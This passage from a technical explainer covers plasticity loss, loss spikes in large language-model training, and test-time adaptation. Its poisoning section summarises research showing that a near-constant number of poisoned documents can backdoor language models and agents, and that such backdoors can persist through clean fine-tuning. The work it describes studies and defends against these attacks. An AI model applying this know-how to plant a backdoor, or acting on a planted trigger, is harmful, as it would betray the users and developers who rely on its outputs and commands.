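Liu and Mou suggest that an abrupt change leaves the weights in a poor local minimum of the new loss, while a gradual one lets them follow a good minimum as it moves. They prove that gradient descent can follow the minimum if each small change of task only slightly stretches or turns the loss surface, and if the surface curves upwards in every direction around the minimum. The proof relies heavily on the first assumption, which ensures that a good minimum stays good, because stretching or turning a surface doesn't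 change the height of its minima. But new random labels may not change the surface in this way, and large networks usually have flat directions at their minima, which violates the second assumption. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, but they didn't establish that the failed networks were at local minima.

The result suggests that benchmarks with abrupt task changes exaggerate the danger for systems whose surroundings change slowly. When a change is sudden, engineers could still phase in the new data if they have kept the old data and can wait.

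### Large language models

Developers usually train a language model once on a large collection of text, fine-tune it on a few smaller ones, and then freeze its weights. Dohare and colleagues don't expect loss of plasticity to matter much in that case, because there are few tasks. It would matter more for a model that had to keep learning for years.

The most direct evidence comes from *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), which trained GPT-style models on a changing series of languages and tested how well they could still learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings, all lost plasticity. Larger models lost it later, but doubling the parameters less than doubled the time before the decline. The models also lost plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout, so prolonged training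 alone may be enough to cause the loss.

Han and colleagues trained a GPT model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture that included a much larger web collection. The longer they trained on Wikipedia alone past the best point, the worse the model did on the mixture. FIRE prevented most of this harm. A full reset did worse than no repair, because losing the model's knowledge hurt performance more than restoring its plasticity helped.

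Resetting dormant units may not work well for language models. Liu and Mou trained a cut-down version of T5, a text-to-text model, on a series of ciphers, and its score on unseen text dropped to 20% after 50 tasks. Shrink and perturb prevented this drop, but resetting dormant units did not. They cite work suggesting that the smooth activation functions and normalisation in transformers keep units from dying, which would leave few units to reset. The share of dormant units would then also be a poor warning sign for these models.

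All of these models are tiny compared with the ones companies now deploy. If the measured trend continues, the performance of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would also decline eventually, but much later. Nobody has published a test at that size.

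## Loss spikes while a large language model is being trained

Developers usually train a very large language model only once, in a run that lasts weeks or months. During the run, the loss sometimes jumps within a few steps. Most of these loss spikes fade by themselves, but some last long enough to threaten the whole run. An obvious possible cause is the text in the latest batch, which comes from ordinary collections and was not planted by anyone.

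A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%.

### Suspect batches

The best-known early case is PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters. Its loss spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes. After a spike, PaLM's developers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before it, skipped the batch that had triggered the spike, and continued training.

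*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also trained on the suspect batches from different checkpoints, and that the spikes did not recur. So the batches weren't harmful by themselves, but they could still have been harmful to a network with particular weights, much as the corrupted example in the first section killed a unit at one learning rate but not at another. The usual repair changed both the starting point and the data, so it doesn't show whether skipping the batch was necessary.

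Some defects in training text show up in the loss. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose loss spiked twice at the very beginning of training. The developers traced both spikes to sequences with hardly any variety, such as a single token repeated 8,192 times, and then removed every sequence with fewer than 82 different tokens. Duplicated passages, which appeared at regular intervals because of how the developers had sorted the data, made the loss dip briefly but had no measurable effect on training.

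### Measuring a spike

The most detailed record comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 375 billion parameters and learned from about 33.6 million tokens at each step. To count spikes in the same way for every model, the team used a detector from *K2-V2* (2025), the report on its previous model. The detector computes a robust z-score,

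z = (y − m) / (1.4826 · MAD).

Here y is the loss at the current step and m is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. MAD is the median distance between each loss in that window and its own rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. A spike episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

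Suppose the window holds five losses, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, and we measure the distances from a single median. The median is 0.89 and the distances are 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so the MAD is 0.01. If the next loss is 1.07, then z = 0.18/0.0148, or about 12, which counts as a spike, as would any loss above about 0.964.

Using medians keeps one spike from hiding the next. If the last of the five losses had been 18 instead of 0.91, the median and the MAD would not have changed, and 1.07 would still score 12. The mean would have risen to 4.3, so a detector based on the mean would treat 1.07 as unusually low.

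The score measures how unusual a loss is, not how dangerous it is. The program that monitored the 375B run in real time used a simpler test, restarting training if ten consecutive losses all exceeded 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2. A single step with a loss of 1.07 would not have triggered a restart.

### Spikes in six models

When engineers restart a run from an earlier checkpoint, they discard everything the network learned after that checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team counted spikes in this discarded training as well as in the training that led to the final model. In the table, a rollback means a return of more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

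| Run | Steps | Episodes kept | Episodes discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

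The 375B model had 154 spike episodes on the path that engineers kept and 222 on branches that they discarded. The 222 include repeats, because a spike that recurred when the same steps were replayed was counted each time. Of the 40 rollbacks, 35 followed a spike. The longest rollback went back 4,217 steps and discarded training on about 141 billion tokens.

Most spikes were short. In phase 1, half of the spikes on the kept path lasted four steps or fewer, but the typical one peaked at a z-score of about 17 and the largest at about 950.

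Among the smaller models, the 3.7B and 36B models saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate, yet the 3.7B model's kept path had 225 episodes and the 36B model's had 30. The 7B and 32B models also shared their batches, and had 403 and 100 episodes. If certain batches derailed any model trained on them, the counts within each pair should be much closer. A few batches may still have disturbed both models in a pair, and ruling that out would require comparing the steps at which the spikes began.

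The timing of the spikes also suggests that the text did not cause them. The team shuffled its web text across the whole collection, so bad batches should be as common late in training as early. But in the 0.9B run, whose learning rate fell steadily, nearly all the spikes came early. The other runs held their peak learning rate to the end, and the team suspects that this is why they kept spiking.

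### The stretch near step 199,540

Part of the 375B run nearly repeats PaLM's test. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. A model that gave all 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 12.4, so at that moment the network was doing worse than guessing at random.

The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again at nearly the same place. Of ten such restarts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between steps 199,538 and 199,542. Engineers then replayed training from step 196,000, and the run passed those steps without a spike. Four later restarts from step 199,500 did too.

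Spikes soon came back near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this point only after a rollback to step 200,000.

The team's account doesn't say whether the replays used the same batches in the same order, so the role of the training text is unclear. If the batches and their order were the same, a batch near step 199,540 may have set off the spikes, but it did no harm to the network trained onward from step 196,000. If the order changed, the weights and optimiser state saved at step 199,500 were probably already about 40 steps from failure, whatever text came next. In either case, at least part of the cause was in the checkpoint saved at step 199,500.

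Replaying the same data with perfectly repeatable arithmetic would have reproduced the spike, so something must have differed. The difference may have been only rounding, since parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time. Rolling back further gives such small differences more steps in which to grow. Repeatedly restarting from step 199,500 in effect trapped the run, but restarting from an earlier step did not.

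Engineers rarely leave a bad spike alone, so it is harder to tell whether one would do lasting damage. At step 84,114 the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still above its normal level when the branch ended, 433 steps after the onset. The run was restarted from step 82,001, and the loss did not rise this way in the replay. We don't know whether the damaged network would have recovered in another thousand steps, and nobody has measured a recovery gap for it.

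### Lower test scores without a spike

A model's test scores can fall sharply during training even when its loss curve is smooth. The K2-Horizon team tested its models regularly, both in the main part of training and in a later stage on more carefully chosen text. About 20,000 steps into that later stage, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, dropped by about 28 percentage points. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped by about 15. The training loss showed no matching spike. By the next test, both scores were higher than before the drop.

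The 375B model had similar but milder drops on a reasoning test and a programming test, which also disappeared by the next checkpoint. The team doesn't identify a cause. One possible cause is a small change in how the model presents its answers. This could lower a test score by many points but barely affect the loss, because the loss averages over every token, while a test score can depend on a few tokens at the end of an answer.

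### Adam's delayed reaction

If the text is not enough to explain the spikes, the optimiser is a natural place to look. Most language-model developers use some form of Adam, which divides each weight's step by √v. As we saw in the previous section, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and it reacts slowly when the gradient g suddenly grows:

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces loss spikes to a preceding period of small gradients. Each update changes v, Adam's running average of the squared gradient, by (1 − β₂)(g² − v), so v keeps falling as long as the gradient is smaller than √v, even if the gradient has started to grow. Because Adam divides by √v, its steps get longer relative to the gradient as v falls.

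Their simplest example has one weight θ and a bowl-shaped loss θ²/2, whose gradient is θ. Without momentum, each Adam step multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v. If η/√v is 0.5, θ halves at every step. If v has shrunk so far that η/√v is 2.5, each step multiplies θ by −1.5. The weight then jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, landing further from the bottom each time, and the loss grows more than 3,000-fold in ten steps. Eventually the gradient becomes large enough to raise v, the steps shorten, and the loss falls again.

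This spike can happen without bad data, and it can't be an escape from a local minimum, because the bowl has only one minimum. It also explains why β₂ matters. When a gradient reaches ten times √v, one step raises v by about 10% if β₂ is 0.999, but nearly sixfold if β₂ is 0.95. In one test with β₂ = 0.99 and momentum, v kept falling for about 60 steps after the weight had become unstable. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, the loss only fluctuated slightly.

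Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with about 10 million parameters. All seven of its spikes occurred when the curvature in the direction of the gradient, adjusted for Adam's scaling, stayed above the limit for stable steps. In a model with 187 million parameters, lowering β₂ from 0.999 made spikes less frequent. These results are good evidence that the lag contributes to spikes at these sizes. But K2-Horizon used β₂ = 0.95 for all its models, so a lower β₂ doesn't prevent every spike. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that in large models the shape of the loss surface probably also contributes.

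*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates how the shape could matter, using a model that fits the product of two weights to a target, as in the random-label section. If training starts where the valley is too steep for the learning rate, the weights bounce between its walls. In the paper's example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle in a flatter part of the valley. A spike can therefore move a network to different weights without making it worse. The paper leaves open whether spikes in large runs are events of this type, ordinary instabilities, or escapes from one basin to another.

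### Growing logits and rounded numbers

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by computing e^z for each logit z and dividing by the total, Z. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies each e^z and Z by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

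Adam tends to make the average logit drift. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is correct. The slopes of the loss with respect to their logits are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to zero, so plain gradient descent wouldn't change the average logit for that input. Adam divides each slope by a running average of its size. If those averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the results are −1, 3 and 2, which add up to 4, so the average logit changes.

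The drift would be harmless with exact arithmetic. But developers usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that saves time and memory and keeps only two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers grows from about 0.008 between 1 and 2 to 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. Subtracting 1,025 from both logits should not change these probabilities, but BF16 rounds both results to −1,024, and the probabilities become 50% each.

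Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing only the precision of the last layer. They trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, far more than models this small are usually trained on. In some of these runs, the loss looked normal for most of training, then rose steadily without recovering. The table shows how many of five runs failed this way. FP32 is a 32-bit format, and mixed precision stores the weights in FP32 but computes in BF16.

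| Peak learning rate | BF16 throughout | Mixed precision | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not tested |
| 0.01 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | not tested |
| 0.03 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | not tested |
| 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs stayed stable. This is strong evidence that rounding turned the growth into failure. No unusual text was involved. The failures came late, so a shorter test run would have missed them.

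The paper's main limits are the size of its models, which ranged from 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and its deliberately raised learning rates. K2-Horizon's rule for choosing a learning rate, extended to 28 million parameters, gives a rate of roughly 0.004 to 0.005. By that rough guide, runs with BF16 throughout failed at fairly ordinary rates, but runs in mixed precision, the usual choice for large models, failed only at rates several times higher. Weight decay would also have delayed the failures, but these runs didn't use it.

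### When skipping a batch only postpones the spike

The same researchers also studied short spikes from which the model recovered, again at raised learning rates. During these spikes, a tiny share of the tokens accounted for most of the loss. In the worst case, a model with 162 million parameters had to complete "Commandery" after "Command". The text was unusual but not corrupt, yet the loss on that one token was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss to 12.7.

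The researchers then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above its recent average and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but more spikes soon followed. Ignoring the worst 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes, but the model learned less well. So the batches triggered the spikes, but the instability was already in the weights or the optimiser.

Adding adjustable scales to the normalisation layers, a small change to the network, worked much better. It removed the short spikes in all five pairs of runs that Chen and colleagues compared. Many current language models have these scales, and the late failures in the table happened in models that already had them.

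### What each remedy treats

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping | The size of an unusually large gradient | Steps that are too long because v is too small |
| Skip and retry | Which batch the network meets in its current state | The state that made the batch harmful |
| Rollback | The weights and optimiser state | Whatever led to the spike |
| z-loss | The growth of the logits | Instability elsewhere in the network |
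| Higher precision | The rounding of the logits | The growth of the logits |

Gradient clipping rescued the single ReLU unit in the first section, but it didn't prevent all loss spikes in the K2-Horizon team's 375B model. The team capped the length of the whole gradient at 1, and the cap took effect on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2. There might have been more spikes without it, but clipping can't help much in the quiet period that Bai and colleagues describe, when the gradients are small.

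Skip and retry cancels the update when a spike appears and randomly returns the same data to later batches. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, credits this method with a better training loss and steadier gains on benchmarks. The method makes sense only if the same text is harmless at another point in training, as PaLM's test suggested. The result seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that skipping only postpones spikes. However, their models were far smaller and trained at raised learning rates, so they may have been too unstable for a skipped batch to help.

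Rollback is the most general repair because it undoes the damage regardless of the cause. It is also expensive, and the stretch near step 199,540 shows that a nearby checkpoint may already be too late. For this reason, *K2-V2* recommends automatic rollbacks only for wide spikes, which persist over many steps, since narrow ones usually go away without intervention. *Every FLOP Counts* makes the same distinction and warns that wide spikes can push benchmark scores close to random guessing. Some developers also lower the learning rate before restarting. According to *COPUS*, the developers of the language model OPT did this.

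PaLM's developers introduced the z-loss, which adds a penalty of λ(log Z)² to the loss, usually with λ = 0.0001. Logits of 0 and 1 give the same exact probabilities as logits of −1,025 and −1,024, but the penalty is about 0.0002 for the first pair and about 105 for the second. The penalty therefore strongly discourages logits far from zero. In Chen and colleagues' tests at a learning rate of 0.1, the z-loss prevented all the late failures of the 28-million-parameter models.

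Computing the last layer in FP32 also prevented them, but it slows down one of the largest calculations in the network and doubles the memory that the logits need. As a less demanding alternative, Chen and colleagues propose using SGD with momentum for the last layer only, so that the average logit doesn't drift. In a 404-million-parameter model without adjustable scales, at a learning rate of 0.3, this gave a final loss of 3.17, compared with 6.59 for the z-loss and 28.2 for Adam alone. They applied all these remedies from the start of training, so the results don't show whether any of them could help a model recover once its loss has begun to climb.

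## Deliberately poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples on purpose. The loss spikes in the previous section involved ordinary text that nobody had chosen to cause trouble. An attacker usually controls only a small share of the data, whereas the random-label experiments randomised every label, but the attacker can choose the poisoned examples to do as much harm as possible.

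Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a network's accuracy on inputs in general, whereas a backdoor produces a fault only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This difference affects recovery because clean examples produce large gradients when the network gets them wrong, but almost none when its only fault depends on a trigger they don't contain.

### Cancelling the clean gradient

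Suppose an attacker wants training to end at particular weights that perform badly. Training can settle there only if the overall gradient is zero, so the poisoned examples' gradients must cancel those of the clean ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, express this condition as

g_clean(w) + ε · g_poison(w) = 0

where w stands for the target weights, the two g's are average gradients at those weights, and ε is the number of poisoned examples per clean example. A target is reachable at a given ε if some choice of poisoned data satisfies the condition.

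In regression, a single poisoned example can be enough to make a model learn the weight an attacker wants. For example, a model that outputs wx might be trained on the clean data from the first section, which follow y = x at x = 1, 2 and 3, while the attacker wants it to learn w = −1. At that weight, the slopes of the three squared errors are −4, −16 and −36, for a total of −56. A poisoned example at x = 3 has a slope of −18 − 6y, which cancels that total when y is about −12.3. Because the loss is bowl-shaped, gradient descent on these four examples ends at w = −1 from any start. With 3,000 clean examples instead of three, one poisoned example would still be enough, but its y would have to be about −9,336.

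Classifiers are harder to move because the logistic loss limits how much one example can contribute. In the one-weight classifier from the section on adversarial training, x = 0.5 is in class +1 and x = −0.5 is in class −1, so any negative w gets both wrong. A poisoned example has a small slope if its x is small. It also has a small slope if its x is very large, because the target classifier already classifies it correctly with confidence. The slope is largest at an x in between, where it is about 0.278/|w|.

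| Target w | Slope from clean data | Largest slope from a poisoned example | Poisoned examples needed per 100 clean | Same, if x must stay within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.262 | 1.392 | 19 | 111 |
| −1 | 0.311 | 0.278 | 112 | 165 |
| −2 | 0.366 | 0.139 | 263 | 272 |

Poisoned inputs that stay within the range of the clean inputs must outnumber them to reach any of these targets. Once the poisoned data is removed, it no longer cancels the clean slope, and training moves w back to positive values, so this classifier is not trapped. In a deep network, cancelling the gradient may not be enough for the attacker, because the target could be a saddle point or training could end at a different minimum.

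### Accuracy lost to a small share of poison

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They chose damaging target weights, searched for poisoned images whose gradients nearly cancelled those of the clean images, and trained each network from scratch on both kinds of image. The table gives the resulting loss of test accuracy in percentage points. The last column gives estimates of how much poisoned data would make the target weights reachable.

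| Data set and network | Clean accuracy | 3 poisoned per 100 clean | 10 per 100 | 100 per 100 | Estimated threshold per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.4% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 115 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.1% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 108 |

Two earlier attacks on the same ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by only about 6 points at the lowest share of poisoned data. A share below the threshold can still do serious harm without reaching the exact target. Logistic regression lost nearly 64 points with less than a tenth of the estimated amount. The estimates are also higher than the minimum that the paper proves for problems with many classes, which is about four times lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

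However, the attack assumes the attacker knows the network's design and its clean training data. Its strongest MNIST results also used pixel values outside the normal range. At 10 poisoned images per 100, restricting those images to the normal range cut the loss for logistic regression from 63.8 points to 26.8.

Other defences had mixed results. Sever, which removes training examples with unusual gradients, nearly halved the harm to logistic regression at the lowest share of poisoned data, but recovered only 4 of the 63.8 points lost at 10 poisoned examples per 100. Another method trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and combines their votes. With 3,000 parts, it reduced the convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 2.8 to 1.5 points at 0.8 poisoned images per 100. But splitting the data lowered clean accuracy from 99.1% to 93.2%, so the undefended network was still more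 accurate.

These experiments don't include later training on clean data. Logistic regression should recover with such training because its loss is convex. A deep network could end up at a worse solution than a freshly initialised network would, as networks did after memorising random labels, but that would need a separate test.

### Why a backdoor needs so few examples

Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the fault. They also check that the network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, including those with a similar phrase. A poisoned network is usually about as accurate as an unpoisoned one on clean test data, so the two have to be compared on inputs that contain the trigger. The trigger works only because the network was trained on poisoned data, unlike an adversarial example, which requires no tampering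 with training.

Adding a second weight to the one-weight classifier shows why clean data does so little to counter the poisoned examples. Let the score be wx + vt, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training on clean data has brought w to 10, so the score at x = 0.5 is 5 without the trigger. The poisoned examples have x = 0.5 and t = 1 but the label −1, and the classifier outputs −1 for them once v falls below −5. Clean examples have t = 0, so changing v doesn't affect their scores.

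Every clean example has t = 0, so its loss doesn't depend on v, and only the poisoned examples move v. If training processes one example at a time with a learning rate of 0.1, and the clean data keeps w near 10, about 60 poisoned examples are enough, whether they are scattered among a thousand clean examples or a billion.

Further training on clean examples does not remove the fault, because the clean loss is flat in the direction of v and so leaves v unchanged. Examples that pair the trigger with the correct label would raise v again, and L2 regularisation would slowly shrink it towards zero. In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger also affect other inputs, so clean training can disturb a backdoor even if no example contains the trigger.

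### The near-constant number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in large language models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each model's training text. These documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

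They measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Text in which every token had a probability of 1% would have a perplexity of 100. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. When each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text per poisoned document, but this had little effect on the result. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

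Fine-tuning gave similar results. When GPT-3.5-turbo was trained to answer in German after a trigger, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula the team fitted to results for a different backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit as well.

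The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples placed at the end of Llama's fine-tuning had little effect when the learning rate had fallen close to zero.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested the effect of further training on clean text using saved checkpoints of Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion parameters, rather than the models they had trained from scratch. They first planted a backdoor that switched Pythia's output from English to German. The attack initially succeeded almost every time. Over at least 1,700 steps of training on clean text, its success rate declined slowly, but the backdoor didn't disappear.

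In one run, the backdoor weakened roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount of its effect, and recovery kept getting slower. Clean training in the same run quickly stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the remaining backdoor harder to notice. The rate of decline also depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed among the batches, even when the backdoors worked equally well at the start.

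Clean fine-tuning did better. When all of Llama's poisoned examples came first, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success close to zero. Examples that directly opposed the fault worked much faster. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 German questions with English answers cut the attack's success to below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the Pythia backdoor. However, a developer has to know or guess what the fault is to choose such examples.

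The Pythia backdoor persisted through the clean pretraining that the team tried, but fine-tuning aimed at the backdoor removed it. This is better evidence of slow recovery than of a local minimum, because the backdoor's success rate was still falling and nobody examined the curvature of the loss.

### Poison that survives fine-tuning

Developers normally turn a pretrained model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, often followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether this procedure, carried out with clean data, removes the effects of earlier poisoning. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then applied both stages.

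| Planted fault | Needs a trigger | How they measured it | Still present after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with perplexity above 100 | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt repeated | Yes |
| False or biased comparisons | No | Whether the model finds the planted answer more probable | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | A classifier that flags unsafe answers | No measurable effect |

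The poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these briefly trained models may have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour, so the exception may not show that safety training repairs a backdoor.

The gibberish fault also survived fine-tuning when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. That is about a million tokens, more than twice the total in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so the two studies together don't establish that a fault planted with 250 documents would survive fine-tuning.

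In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to agents that run commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The table shows how often, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

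| Parameters | Trigger occurs naturally in the user's request | Attacker must insert a rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes these figures much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. If every request had the same 8% chance per attempt, about 93% would produce the command at least once. An 8% chance per attempt is still a serious fault in an agent that many people use every day.

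For the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the attack's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was low before fine-tuning because the model hadn't yet learned the format of agent requests, so in this case clean training brought out the fault instead of removing it. The poisoning didn't show up on ordinary benchmarks either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

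The near-constant number doesn't mean that 250 documents are enough for every fault. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave 0.8%, so the exact rates at these low shares are unreliable.

### Filtering the data

Filtering removes poisoned documents before they can change the weights, but when a fixed number is enough for an attack to work, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. If 250 documents suffice, the filter must remove more than 90% when the attacker plants 2,500 and more than 99% when the attacker plants 25,000. Developers can tolerate more false alarms here than with the image detectors described earlier, because losing some good web pages does little harm.

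Zhang and colleagues expect perplexity filters to catch some gibberish but not poison written in ordinary English, though they didn't test any filters. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was also ordinary prose. *TraceGuard* (2026) argues that poisoned examples must share a pattern whose combined effect on training is strong enough to produce the fault. A filter could look for that pattern, although the pattern may be hard to distinguish from the many harmless ones in a large collection.

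Checking training examples one at a time can miss dangers that arise only when they are combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor by itself but plant a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example contains both the trigger and the fault, a network can learn to produce the fault all the time. With clean examples added, it can learn to produce the fault only when the trigger is present. Mixing in similar clean data is therefore not a safe remedy, and it differs from training on clean data afterwards.

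### Retraining and unlearning

If developers identify all the poisoned data, they can delete it and train a new network from scratch. This removes the harm completely but may be too expensive for a large model. Retraining also fails if they miss too much of the poison, because what remains can create the same backdoor in the new network, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Ideally, the result would be equivalent to a network retrained without those examples (*Delta-Influence*, 2024). Schoepf and Foster developed a method for cases where only some of the poisoned examples are known. It removed backdoors more effectively than the method it builds on and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

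Unlearning can be unreliable even when all the poisoned examples are known. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. One method maintained test accuracy when unlearning 2,500 wrongly labelled images, but not when unlearning 5,000.

Because developers can't guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, for example by requiring a person to approve risky ones. These checks leave the backdoor in the weights, but they can stop a harmful command even when developers don't know the trigger.

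## Networks that keep updating themselves on unfamiliar inputs

Poisoned data damages a network during training. If the network keeps learning once people start using it, their inputs can also damage its weights, even when nobody intends harm.

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained network on the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. It is meant to recover the accuracy that a network with fixed weights loses on unfamiliar inputs, such as foggy images. Without labels, the updates have to rely on the network's own predictions. Bad updates can leave the network less accurate than if it had not been adapted, and the damage remains when the images are clear again.

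### Tent

The best-known method comes from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, who trained networks to become more confident. Their loss is the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …),

which is high when the network is unsure. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes give an entropy of 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.325, and complete certainty gives zero.

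Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers. For each channel, such a layer turns a value x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. The method has four steps:

1. Freeze all the weights except γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the total, and discard the values of μ and σ saved from training.
2. Take a batch of new images, calculate μ and σ from that batch, and output the predictions.
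3. Calculate the average entropy of those predictions.
4. Change γ and β by one gradient step to lower it, then go on to the next batch.

This can work because confident predictions on corrupted images are right more often than unsure ones. On ImageNet-C, Tent averaged a 44.0% error rate, compared with 49.9% for recalculating μ and σ alone and 50.2% for a leading method of robust training. On the most severe corruptions of CIFAR-10, Tent lowered the error rate from 40.8% to 14.3%. Recalculating μ and σ alone lowered it to 17.3%, so the entropy steps contributed only three of the 26.5 percentage points.

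Wang and colleagues also report that Tent raised a network's error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% when the network, trained on handwritten digits, was tested on house numbers in photographs.

### Why confidence is a risky goal

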